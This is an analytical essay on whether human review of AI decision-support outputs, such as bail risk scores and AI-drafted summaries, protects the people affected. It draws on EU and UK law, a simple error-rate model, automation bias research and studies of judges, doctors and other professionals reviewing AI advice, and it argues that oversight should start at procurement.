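# Whether human review of AI outputs is a sufficient safeguard, and when oversight should begin at procurement

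## Human review of AI outputs, and the stages before it

Human review of AI outputs means that an institution lets software contribute to a decision only if a person looks at what the software produced. Courts, welfare agencies, police forces, hospitals and city governments use it, and many laws treat it as a main protection for the people the decisions affect. Legal texts often call it human oversight.

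A criminal court might buy a decision support system, which is software that gives a score, recommendation, summary or draft to a person who formally makes the decision. In this example, the system reads each arrested person's file, scores the risk that the person will miss a hearing or be arrested again, and recommends release or detention until trial. The court tells its judges to check each recommendation before they sign an order. This set-up is called human-in-the-loop, meaning that a person checks each output of an AI system and can accept, change or reject it. A judge's decision to depart from the recommendation is called an override.

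People can also oversee a system without reviewing each output. The 2019 ethics guidelines from the European Commission's expert group on AI name two looser models, which In Principle's legal commentary *Human oversight of AI systems* presents alongside the first. In the "human-on-the-loop" model, a person monitors the running system. In the "human-in-command" model, people control the system as a whole, including whether and when to use it. At the court, an administrator might monitor the system by following monthly figures on how often it recommends detention, and for whom, without opening a case file. The administrator may notice a drift in the recommendations that no single judge could see, but this does little for a defendant whom a judge has already detained.

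An appeal comes later still, and a detained defendant may have spent weeks in a cell before a higher court looks at the case again. Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto show in Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025) that EU law uses checks at all these points. The AI Act provides for oversight of systems in operation, data protection law provides for human intervention in some automated decisions, and the Digital Services Act provides for qualified staff to handle complaints after a platform has removed a post, even if software made the first decision alone. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which polices the EU institutions' own use of personal data, concentrates on oversight during operation. It considers this stage potentially the most consequential because a person can still step in before the output takes effect.

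Output review is a person's check of an output the system has produced, before or after the decision takes effect. The judge's check and an appeal that re-examines the recommendation are both output review, and neither covers whether the court should have the system at all.

### The stages of a purchased system

Other people make a long series of decisions before the first recommendation reaches a judge. These decisions usually come in the order below, although the offices responsible differ between countries and a small purchase may combine several steps.

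1. Need. Court leaders or a justice ministry decide that something is wrong, such as crowded jails or uneven bail decisions, and that it calls for a remedy.
2. Decision to buy. The same leaders, with whoever holds the budget, choose software over other remedies, such as more judges or text messages that remind defendants of their hearings.
3. Specification. Procurement and IT staff, sometimes with judges, write down what the system must predict, from which data, how accurately, and what it must show its user.
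4. Choice of vendor. A panel of officials compares the bids of the companies that offer to supply the system.
5. Contract. Lawyers for the court and the vendor settle the price, access to data and documentation, rights to test the system, liability, and the terms on which either side can leave.
6. Testing. The vendor tests its product, and the court's technical staff or an outside evaluator may test it again on local cases. The court administration decides whether the results are good enough.
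7. Use. Court managers decide which cases the system will cover, which judges will see its output, and how much time a judge has for each file.
8. Output review. The individual judge decides whether to follow the recommendation.
9. Appeal. The defendant, usually with a lawyer, decides whether to challenge the order, and a higher court rules on it.
10. Renewal or withdrawal. The court administration or ministry decides whether to keep the system when the contract runs out, or sooner if something goes wrong.

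Procurement is how an institution defines a need, chooses a product, and agrees and manages the contract. It takes up the first five stages and continues in the background until the last. Institutional oversight is an organisation's control over whether and how it uses a system, as distinct from one person's check of one output.

The EU AI Act divides duties in a similar way. The provider, usually the vendor, must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it. The deployer, the institution that uses the system in its own work, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A national authority can order a system off the market if it is dangerous and breaks the Act. In Principle points out that no article explicitly tells deployers to keep a system under human oversight. The commentary concludes that the duty still exists, mainly because deployers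 must follow the provider's instructions for use, and those instructions must describe the oversight measures. If that reading is right, the duties of the judge at stage eight depend partly on instructions the vendor wrote before the sale.

### Why institutions want a reviewer

People want a human reviewer because they expect two conflicting things of public decisions. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes the conflict using the political scientist Michael Lipsky's work on "street-level bureaucrats", the judges, police officers, teachers and social workers who apply general policy to particular people. These officials should treat everyone alike, which favours fixed rules, but they should also respond to the case in front of them, which requires discretion. Governments like software because it promises consistency, and some research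 finds that algorithms predict more accurately and fairly than officials do. But algorithms in criminal justice, policing, education and welfare have also had high error rates, and many have disadvantaged women, minorities and people on low incomes.

One purpose of human review is to catch errors. A judge may notice, for example, that the file attributes another man's conviction to the defendant. A reviewer can also treat the case individually. A judge can ask why a defendant missed an earlier hearing, whereas a score follows the rules and data its designers gave it. If those don't cover the reason for an absence, the system will count a hearing missed during a week in hospital as a failure to appear.

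Institutions also want someone to be answerable for decisions. A judge signs the order, gives reasons and can face an appeal, which a score cannot do. Institutions also want to reassure the people affected. Green cites research in which people found algorithmic decisions less fair and trustworthy than human ones, and found being evaluated by an algorithm dehumanising. Protesters have objected too, with placards reading "Families over Algorithms".

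A reviewer may serve some of these purposes and fail at others. For example, a reviewer's signature can reassure people even if the reviewer lacks the skill or time to catch errors. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a screening tool to help decide which reports of child neglect and abuse to investigate. The county responded to public concern by stressing that supervisors kept "full discretion", and argued that the tool had "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because workers were willing to use their discretion. That argument depends on how well workers correct the tool, so only evidence about their corrections can support it.

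### What the law asks for

Green, a critic of these policies, collected 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of public-sector algorithms. They are 23 enacted or proposed laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court rulings about two contested kinds of American risk tool. Green sorted them by the principle each emphasised and found three types.

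Twenty documents limit decisions made "solely" by a machine. The best known is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such processing includes profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. There are exceptions, with safeguards, for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Twelve of these policies give people a right to request human review after the decision.

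Fourteen documents stress human discretion. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The court allowed judges to consult the score at sentencing if they exercised their own discretion about each defendant.

The remaining seven ask for "meaningful" human input, on the view that some human involvement is only for show. A 2020 Washington State law lets public agencies use facial recognition in certain high-impact decisions only if those decisions "are subject to meaningful human review".

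The counts cover only the documents Green collected, not all the world's laws. All ten documents about the American risk tools fall into the discretion group, so the group's size depends heavily on Green's decision to include them. Of the 23 laws and bills, 20 restrict "solely" automated decisions, which Green ranks as the least demanding approach, and only two require meaningful input.

Criminal cases in the EU come under a separate directive with limits similar to those in Article 22 of the GDPR. Read literally, neither law covers a decision that a judge signs. European data protection authorities rejected that reading in 2018, in guidance requiring a person's involvement to be more than a token gesture. The EU's Court of Justice went further in a 2023 case about a German credit agency (C-634/21). It held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies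 heavily on the score.

The law has changed since Green's survey, most clearly in the United Kingdom. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, replaced the British version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", and anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far profiling produced the result. The Act therefore uses meaningful human involvement, the strictest of Green's three ideas, to define solely automated decisions, the subject of the weakest. But it doesn't define "meaningful", and ministers may declare by regulation that particular cases do or do not qualify.

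The Act also permits more automation. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An organisation may now automate most significant decisions if it informs people and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. Law enforcement authorities can omit these safeguards for listed reasons, such as protecting an investigation, if they soon reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement. The test for the intelligence services is looser. Their decisions count as "entirely" automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them, so a decision falls outside that definition even if nobody uses the opportunity.

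*Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide from London's local government innovation office, LOTI, and the law firm Shoosmiths, explains that human review has two legal functions in British public bodies. It helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and it is a compliance task in its own right.

Article 22 of the GDPR still stands as enacted. The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objected in *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that they would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early compromise draft among member states dropped that change. The Council of the EU announced the governments' negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). A day later, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital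 Omnibus* that talks on a final text could begin only once the European Parliament had agreed its own position.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight. It took effect on 27 July 2026. For the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include the administration of justice (assisting judges, for example), the duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. According to the preamble, the reasons for the delay were late technical standards and the slow establishment of national authorities.

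If a vendor puts a system on the EU market before the AI Act's duties begin, those duties apply only once the system's design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The relevant date is the first sale of that type and model. A court could therefore buy an unchanged copy in 2029 of a product first sold in 2027, and the Act's requirements for human oversight might not bind the vendor or the court until August 2030. In the meantime, the court would have to write those requirements into its specification and contract.

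The court's judges will therefore often be checking the outputs of a system whose main features other people have settled, under rules that call for judges' involvement without defining it. Is their check enough to protect defendants? Which earlier decisions, from the first statement of need to the signing of the contract, should also involve judges, defence lawyers, independent experts or the people the system will score?

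## How a reviewer removes errors and adds them

A reviewer who can change an AI system's recommendation can correct a wrong one or spoil a right one. Policies that require human review rely on reviewers to correct errors, but the risk that they will introduce errors matters as much. Most outputs of a tolerable system are right, so a reviewer has many more chances to spoil an output than to correct one.

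### One review, step by step

At the bail court, a review begins when the judge opens a file and sees the system's output, a high risk score and a recommendation to detain. The judge can miss an error if the screen leaves out the data behind the score, or if there are forty files to finish before lunch. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as signal detection, meaning a search for cues that something is wrong. Reviewers can miss those cues when the interface is badly designed or they have too little viewing time.

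The judge then forms a view of the case, ideally from the file alone. But a judge who has already seen the recommendation may read the file looking for whatever would explain it. Even an independent view can be wrong for the same reason as the system's output. For example, if a clerk has entered someone else's conviction in the file, the mistake may mislead both the system and the judge.

The judge then compares their own answer with the system's. If the two agree, the review usually stops, even when both are wrong. If they disagree, the judge has to work out which answer is wrong, which takes some knowledge of where the system tends to fail and an accurate sense of their own reliability. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, call this ability metacognitive sensitivity.

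Finally, the judge accepts or overrides the AI's output. A judge who doubts it may still accept it, because an override requires a written explanation and the judge will get the blame if a released defendant commits a crime. Another judge may override it because they are more confident in their own view than the file justifies.

### The arithmetic of a yes-or-no decision

Suppose that each recommendation, to detain or to release, is either right or wrong. Three numbers then describe the review:

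- e is the share of the system's outputs that are wrong.
- d is the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects.
- f is the share of the right outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes.

Two kinds of error remain afterwards: the wrong outputs that the reviewer let through, and the right outputs that the reviewer spoiled.

Error after review = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Suppose a system gets a share e of its outputs wrong, and a reviewer corrects a share d of those errors but spoils a share f of the correct outputs. Review lowers the error rate only if the corrections, ed, outnumber the spoiled outputs, (1 − e)f, which requires e to be larger than f/(d + f). Campagner and colleagues prove an equivalent condition, that a reviewer improves on the system alone only if overrides are right more often than they are wrong.

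The table follows a hypothetical reviewer through 1,000 cases with a weaker and a stronger system. The reviewer corrects half of the wrong outputs (d = 50%) and changes one right output in twenty to a wrong one (f = 5%).

| | System wrong in 10% of cases | System wrong in 2% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 100 | 20 |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 50 | 10 |
| Right outputs spoiled | 45 | 49 |
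| Errors after review | 95 (9.5%) | 59 (5.9%) |

The same reviewer slightly lowers the weaker system's error rate but nearly triples the stronger system's. The reviewer removes more errors than they add only when the system's own error rate is above about 9.1%.

A more accurate system therefore needs a better reviewer, especially one who leaves right outputs alone. With the 2% system, a reviewer who caught every error but still spoiled 5% of right outputs (f = 5%) would leave 4.9% of cases wrong. A reviewer who catches half the errors lowers the overall error rate only by spoiling fewer than about 1% of right outputs.

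Campagner and colleagues published counts from two medical studies that show how much f matters. In both, doctors made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. Radiologists reading knee scans corrected about 66% of a simulated AI's wrong answers but also changed 20% of its right ones, so review raised the error rate from about 20% to 23%. Endoscopists judging bowel lesions corrected 42% of a real AI's wrong answers but changed only 5.5% of its right ones, so review lowered the error rate from about 27% to 20%.

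A court can't tell from a low override rate alone whether its judges are rubber-stamping outputs or the system is good. A perfect reviewer of a system that errs in 2% of cases would override it in 2% of cases. Yet the rate of agreement is a popular test of whether review is genuine, and Green notes that some official guidance treats a decision as solely automated if reviewers agree with the system too often. Pressing judges to override more is risky, since a more suspicious judge will probably challenge right and wrong outputs alike, raising both d and f. A judge who has information that the system lacks, such as a hospital letter explaining a missed hearing, can raise d without raising f.

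The formula counts every error equally, although a needless month in jail and a missed hearing are very different harms. With the 2% system, the reviewer corrects ten errors and adds 49. Review would still be worthwhile if each corrected error mattered at least 4.9 times as much as each added one. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, takes a similar approach to time saved with AI, calculating the weight an error would need for the tool to stop being worth using rather than choosing a weight in advance.

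Courts also can't observe e directly in bail cases. A jailed defendant can't miss a hearing, so nobody learns whether the recommendation to detain was right. When an output has more than two possible answers, a reviewer can replace one wrong answer with another, so d should count only overrides that produce the right answer.

A court might require review because it wants a judge to hear the defendant and answer for the order, even if that adds a few errors. That is a respectable position, but a court that takes it can't also cite the review as its protection against the system's mistakes.

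### What moves d and f

In the table d and f stayed fixed while the system improved. Real reviewers adapt to the system in front of them.

Automation bias lowers d. It is the tendency to rely on a system's output, or on the absence of an alert, without enough independent checking. It leads to what Green describes as omission, where a judge misses a danger because the system raised no alert, and commission, where a judge follows a recommendation that evidence in the file contradicts. Complacency, a related problem, appears when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete for attention, according to Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). Judges in a busy bail court work under those conditions. At the extreme, a judge who accepts every output has a d and an f of zero, so the error rate stays at e.

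*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports research in which systems that gave direct answers led people to rely on them more and more. When the systems later gave wrong guidance, those people were worse at detecting even obvious errors.

Anchoring means that a person's judgment stays close to the first answer they saw. A reviewer who anchors on the system's answer never forms the independent view needed for the comparison. In one experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people adopted 61% of the wrong suggestions they saw, not far below the 77% they adopted of the right ones. Reviewers can also anchor on their own opinion. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), people who disagreed with an AI adopted its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right. Anchoring on the system's output tends to lower both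 d and f, while anchoring on one's own opinion tends to raise both.

A risk score can also change what a judge thinks about. Green cites experiments in which these scores led judges, law students and laypeople to give risk more weight relative to other considerations, often without noticing. A judge who rejects a recommendation to detain may still have spent most of the review thinking about danger and very little of it thinking about the defendant's job or children.

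Selective adherence means following advice mainly when it agrees with what one already believes, and it affects some defendants more than others. Suppose a judge expects people from one neighbourhood to reoffend, and so accepts wrong recommendations to detain them and overrides right recommendations to release them. For that group, d falls and f rises, though the judge's overall figures may look acceptable. Green cites American evidence of a similar pattern, in which judges often make harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same score.

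Reviewers also struggle to stay vigilant, and this gets harder as systems improve. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, writing mainly about chemical plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), cites experiments showing that when little is happening, even highly motivated people cannot stay attentive to a source for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Requiring judges to tick a box confirming that they have considered the recommendation could fail in the same way.

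Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* also models a worker who checks an AI, and finds that the worker's incentive to think falls as the AI improves. An experiment with 181 recruiters was consistent with this. According to Harvard D3's summary, recruiters with a weaker AI were less likely to select its preferred candidate automatically. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When better AI makes oversight harder* describes what Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call the human-AI contracting paradox, in which an organisation must pay more to keep people looking for errors as the errors become rarer.

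So d may fall at the same time as e. Suppose the court replaces its 10% system with the 2% one and the judge relaxes, correcting 20% of errors but spoiling only 1% of right outputs. In 1,000 cases, the judge corrects four errors and adds about ten. This judge does less damage than the one in the table, but the court would still have fewer errors without the review.

Skill can fade as well. Bainbridge points out that people recall knowledge easily only if they use it often, and that they acquire it by acting and seeing the results. The first people to monitor an automated plant had learned to run it by hand, and Bainbridge worried that later generations would lack those skills. The comparison with judges is imperfect, because a bail judge still hears lawyers argue and makes the decision, and so gets more practice than an operator who only monitors a plant. But a judge may never learn that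 a particular detention was unnecessary, while an operator usually finds out when a plant is failing.

The "ironies" of Bainbridge's title come from the designer's low opinion of the operator. A designer who thinks people are unreliable automates whatever can be automated and leaves them an arbitrary collection of tasks, including the hardest ones. The designer also asks them to check a machine that was installed because it does the job better than they do. Bainbridge argues that this monitor "has been given an impossible task", because people whose judgment was not good enough to make the decision must now judge which of the computer's decisions to accept.

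That conclusion is too strong for courts. A judge who is no better than the system on average can still help by recognising some of the cases in which it fails, and a judge who can question the defendant has a real chance of doing so. Bainbridge's practical point, that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, still holds.

### Errors that no single case reveals

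The errors discussed so far are scattered, and a careful reader of one file might notice them. Software can also make the same mistake in every case of a certain kind.

The Dutch probation service uses a score called OXREC to estimate whether a suspect or convicted person will reoffend. Probation officers weigh it in their advice to prosecutors and judges. In *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) reported three defects in the software that had made its predictions incorrect since the service introduced it in 2018. The inspectorate estimated from computer simulations that about 21% of cases would have landed in a different risk category, usually a higher one, if the software had worked as intended. According to its press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), the software mixed up the formulas for prisoners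 and suspects and used some incorrect figures. It mostly underestimated the risk, particularly for drug users and people with serious mental illnesses. The service used OXREC about 44,000 times a year, and the faults went unnoticed for years.

A person reviewed each score throughout this period. The service had told staff in an internal podcast that their judgment without OXREC was no better than a coin toss, and it had not explained the tool well enough for them to know when to doubt it. But better-prepared officers would have struggled too, because an officer who sees "low risk" beside a drug user's name has no correct score to compare it with, and "low" is believable for many drug users.

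Later outcomes don't reliably show an individual reviewer whether the scores are right either. Suppose "low risk" is meant to mean that 10 people in 100 reoffend, but because of a software fault the true figure is 20. An officer who follows up 20 people with that label should expect two to reoffend and will typically see four. Even if the score were perfect, four or more would reoffend about 13% of the time, so the officer has no good reason to suspect the software. Across 2,000 people, about 400 would reoffend instead of about 200, a difference too large to be explained by chance.

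An appeal court has the same difficulty as the officer because it also sees one file at a time. Even an administrator who follows monthly figures might miss a fault like OXREC's, because the formulas were wrong from the first day and there were no earlier correct figures to compare with. To find the fault, someone had to compare the software with the method it was supposed to carry out, as the inspectorate did. The inspectorate did not examine how far the wrong scores changed officers' advice or judges' sentences, so the harm to defendants and the public is unknown.

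Repeated errors also change the meaning of d. One reviewer with a d of 50% might catch half the errors of every kind, while another might catch every case of mistaken identity and none of the errors about people with psychosis. The formula gives the same total for both reviewers, but people with psychosis get no protection from the second.

### Scores, drafts and summaries

The judge can't recalculate a score by hand, but can read the file and form their own opinion on the one question the score addresses. A summary of the evidence or a draft judgment contains many statements, any of which may be wrong.

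In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) contrasts generated text with a thermometer reading. A person checking the reading knows that it is a temperature and can compare it with an external standard, but a person checking generated text must work out whether each passage is a fact, an inference, an opinion or something else before choosing a standard for it. Naito argues that this sorting takes no less effort when the model becomes more accurate, because a general-purpose model can still produce any kind of statement. The argument is theoretical, and Naito has not measured the effort.

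Longer outputs are more likely to contain an error, even after review. If a draft contains 50 statements and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is about 39%. A reviewer who catches half the errors and adds none reduces that to about 22%. For a system that gives a single yes-or-no answer, the same reviewer would reduce the chance of an error from 1% to 0.5%.

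Omissions are even harder to catch than false sentences, which a reader can at least check against the source. If a summary leaves out the one witness who supports the defendant, nothing in it shows the gap, and the judge will find it only by reading the file that the summary was meant to replace.

Lijo describes two imaginary analysts with the same AI draft, a one-page brief containing figures from three companies' filings. Writing the brief without AI takes 90 minutes. One analyst checks the draft against the filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six. The second analyst has saved 84 minutes compared with writing the brief without AI, but 28 of those came from not checking, and whoever relies on the two wrong figures will bear the consequences.

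Even so, a sensible person may skip the check. In Lijo's model, checking is worthwhile only while the draft's chance of containing an error is above a threshold. That threshold is the average time it takes to find an error, divided by the difference between the time lost by missing it and the time needed to repair it. If finding an error takes five minutes, repairing it takes ten and missing it loses 600, the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. While the AI model's error rate is above that, an ideally rational worker responds to a better AI model by checking for less time, and the share of drafts that go out with an error stays at 0.85%. These results assume at most one important error per draft and a particular relation between time spent and errors found, so they suggest the direction of the effect but don't predict its size.

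The threshold depends on whose losses the reviewer counts. In a court, an error in a summary mostly harms the defendant. If the court counts only the 60 minutes of extra work the error causes it, the threshold rises to 5/50, or 10%. The court would then stop checking a system that makes an error in one out of eleven drafts.

Reviewers may also misjudge how often the system errs. Lijo tested this with AI reviewers, not people, on briefs of the same kind with nine figures each. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they really were, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. Judges may not react as sharply, but a vendor's optimistic accuracy figure could also lead them to check less and miss more errors.

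If a court buys a summarising tool to save reading time, checking the statements in a summary uses up some of the time saved, and looking for omissions can use up all of it.

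## What studies of human review have found

The values of d and f in the bail court examples were hypothetical. Researchers can estimate real ones by comparing how well the same decisions are made by a person alone, by the software alone, and by a person who sees the software's output. The software helps if people decide better with its output than without it, and human review helps if those people also decide better than the software alone. A study can find either benefit without the other, but a law that treats review as a safeguard depends on the benefit from review.

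### A randomised trial in a bail court

The most direct test in a working court took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing there, the judge chooses between a signature bond, which requires no deposit, and cash bail. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports what was, to the researchers' knowledge, the first real-world randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions. The tool was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses age and criminal history to grade the risk that a person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula then turns the grades into a recommendation. The researchers had a recommendation for every case but gave it to the judge only in randomly selected cases.

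Nobody can see what a jailed defendant would have done if free, but random selection makes it possible to estimate how the score changes the judge's number of errors. Suppose there are 1,000 people in each group. Without the score, the judge gives signature bonds to 750 people, of whom 600 stay out of trouble and 150 don't. With the score, the judge gives them to 760, of whom 620 stay out of trouble and 140 don't. Because the groups were formed at random, both should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. So with the score, about 20 fewer of those people faced cash bail, and ten fewer people who went on to offend got a signature bond. The judge's total number of errors is still unknown, but it fell by about 30.

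Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues' *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) found no such improvement in the real data. Across 1,891 cases, the recommendations did not significantly change the judge's error rate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, reports that judges followed the PSA 70% of the time. That figure overstates the score's influence, because the judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of the cases in which the judge had not seen it. Showing the judge the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, to 75.5%. About 25% of people faced cash bail whether or not the judge had seen the recommendation.

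The judge's review did help, however. The PSA alone would have made significantly more errors about missed hearings and violent crime than the judge did, whether or not the judge saw its recommendation. It tended to recommend cash bail for people who would not have offended. When the judge saw a recommendation and departed from it, the decision was more lenient in 162 of 232 cases. But on this evidence, Dane County's defendants would have done about as well if the county had never used the score.

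The trial covers one county and one simple tool, and the analysis uses interim data. A result that is not statistically significant does not rule out a small benefit or harm. Cash bail is also an imperfect measure of detention, because some people pay it and are released.

### Which judges override well

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined bail decisions in an American city and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The study relied on random assignment of cases to judges, which let the researchers compare stricter and more lenient judges who saw similar defendants.

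Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the successful judges were less likely to release defendants whose case reports showed aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. They also report that the unsuccessful judges were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct before trial. Angelova and colleagues found that the successful judges reacted less to highly salient events. This explanation of the difference between the groups is tentative because the sample had only 62 judges, so the best tenth is about six people.

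The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they involved different tools as well as different judges. The PSA was worse than the Dane County judge, so ordinary overrides could improve on it. If the algorithm had been better, the same overrides might have introduced more errors than they corrected.

Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied a sentencing tool that Virginia introduced in 2003 to divert low-risk people from prison. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges often overrode it, and its influence declined over time. A defendant's age, marital status and job predicted whether judges would be more lenient than the tool advised, while Black defendants received longer sentences than its advice implied. Stevenson and Doleac estimated that full compliance would have shortened sentences and reduced imprisonment, with slightly more reoffending. The legislature had wanted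 roughly this trade-off. The estimate assumes that people in prison would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score, which may be wrong if judges imprisoned them for good reasons that the score did not reflect.

Judges' incentives also affect how often they follow a score. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct changed little. Agreement rates alone would not have shown a court that the results had barely changed.

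*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* points to a similar motive. It uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 40% in marginal cases, where a judge could easily have decided either way. Judges probably followed them because a tool's advice partly shields them from blame if someone they release commits a violent crime. The effect is far larger than Dane County's 5.6 points, but it applies only to marginal cases, and the average effect across all cases can be small even when the effect in those cases is large.

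### Experiments with biased or wrong advice

In an experiment, unlike in a real court, researchers can choose which errors the system makes. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment of this kind, conducted for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one person from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose someone who had performed well.

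One group chose without AI. A second had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. A third had advice from a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate. These professionals still followed it as often as the second group followed the fair model, and their oversight did not prevent its discrimination. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, because people overrode it to suit their own preferences.

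In a conference abstract, Gaudeul and colleagues reported that people followed the AI's advice 55% of the time, whether or not it was biased. This suggests they were not following it blindly, since someone choosing between two applicants at random would agree with the AI about half the time if it always favoured one. The professionals also had a reason to listen to the discriminatory model, which was more accurate by the researchers' own figures (about 91% against 85%), although the researchers did not test either model on a separate set of people. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. An employer could expect a similar result if it tells staff to prevent discrimination but pays them for meeting other goals.

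In a University of Washington experiment, 528 Americans screened candidates for 16 jobs. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that they mirrored the racial bias in simulated AI recommendations, even when that bias was moderate.

Experienced reviewers are less likely to be misled by wrong AI suggestions, but they are still misled often enough to be a concern. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Most clinical work doesn't involve a 30% error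 rate right after a run of correct suggestions, so these figures show how far a trusted system can mislead experts, but not how often this happens in clinical practice.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks. When the people were better than the AI, the combination tended to do better than either alone. Most of these experiments predate the use of language models at work.

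### Reviewing the output of language models

Courts have little direct evidence about language models. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a survey of research on legal AI, found few empirical evaluations, and these measured different tasks. An experiment on debt cases in Los Angeles is the most informative study for a court that wants people to check an AI's reading of a file.

When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, which the court should grant only if the papers meet certain legal requirements. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases, so the court's own check is often the only one. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) estimated that court attorneys spend about four minutes on each case. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court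 had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented it. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none, although six had defects of that kind. These failures occurred in human review that involved no AI.

The researchers built an assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that assesses whether a case meets each requirement and links its answer to highlighted passages in the file. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave them 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. A randomly chosen half used the assistant. On average, those students judged about 94% of requirements correctly, compared with 88% for the others, and were about 26% faster. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students would have avoided.

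The evidence on the most serious errors is thin. When the court should have thrown a case out, students rejected it in eight of 11 reviews without the assistant and nine of 11 with it. The students also had more than twice as long as court staff, and a checklist that the court does not use as standard. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether staff with four minutes would rely on the assistant more heavily, or gain more from it because they now miss so much.

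Doctors reviewing a medical AI assistant's answers also improved, but less than they could have. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology doctors to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

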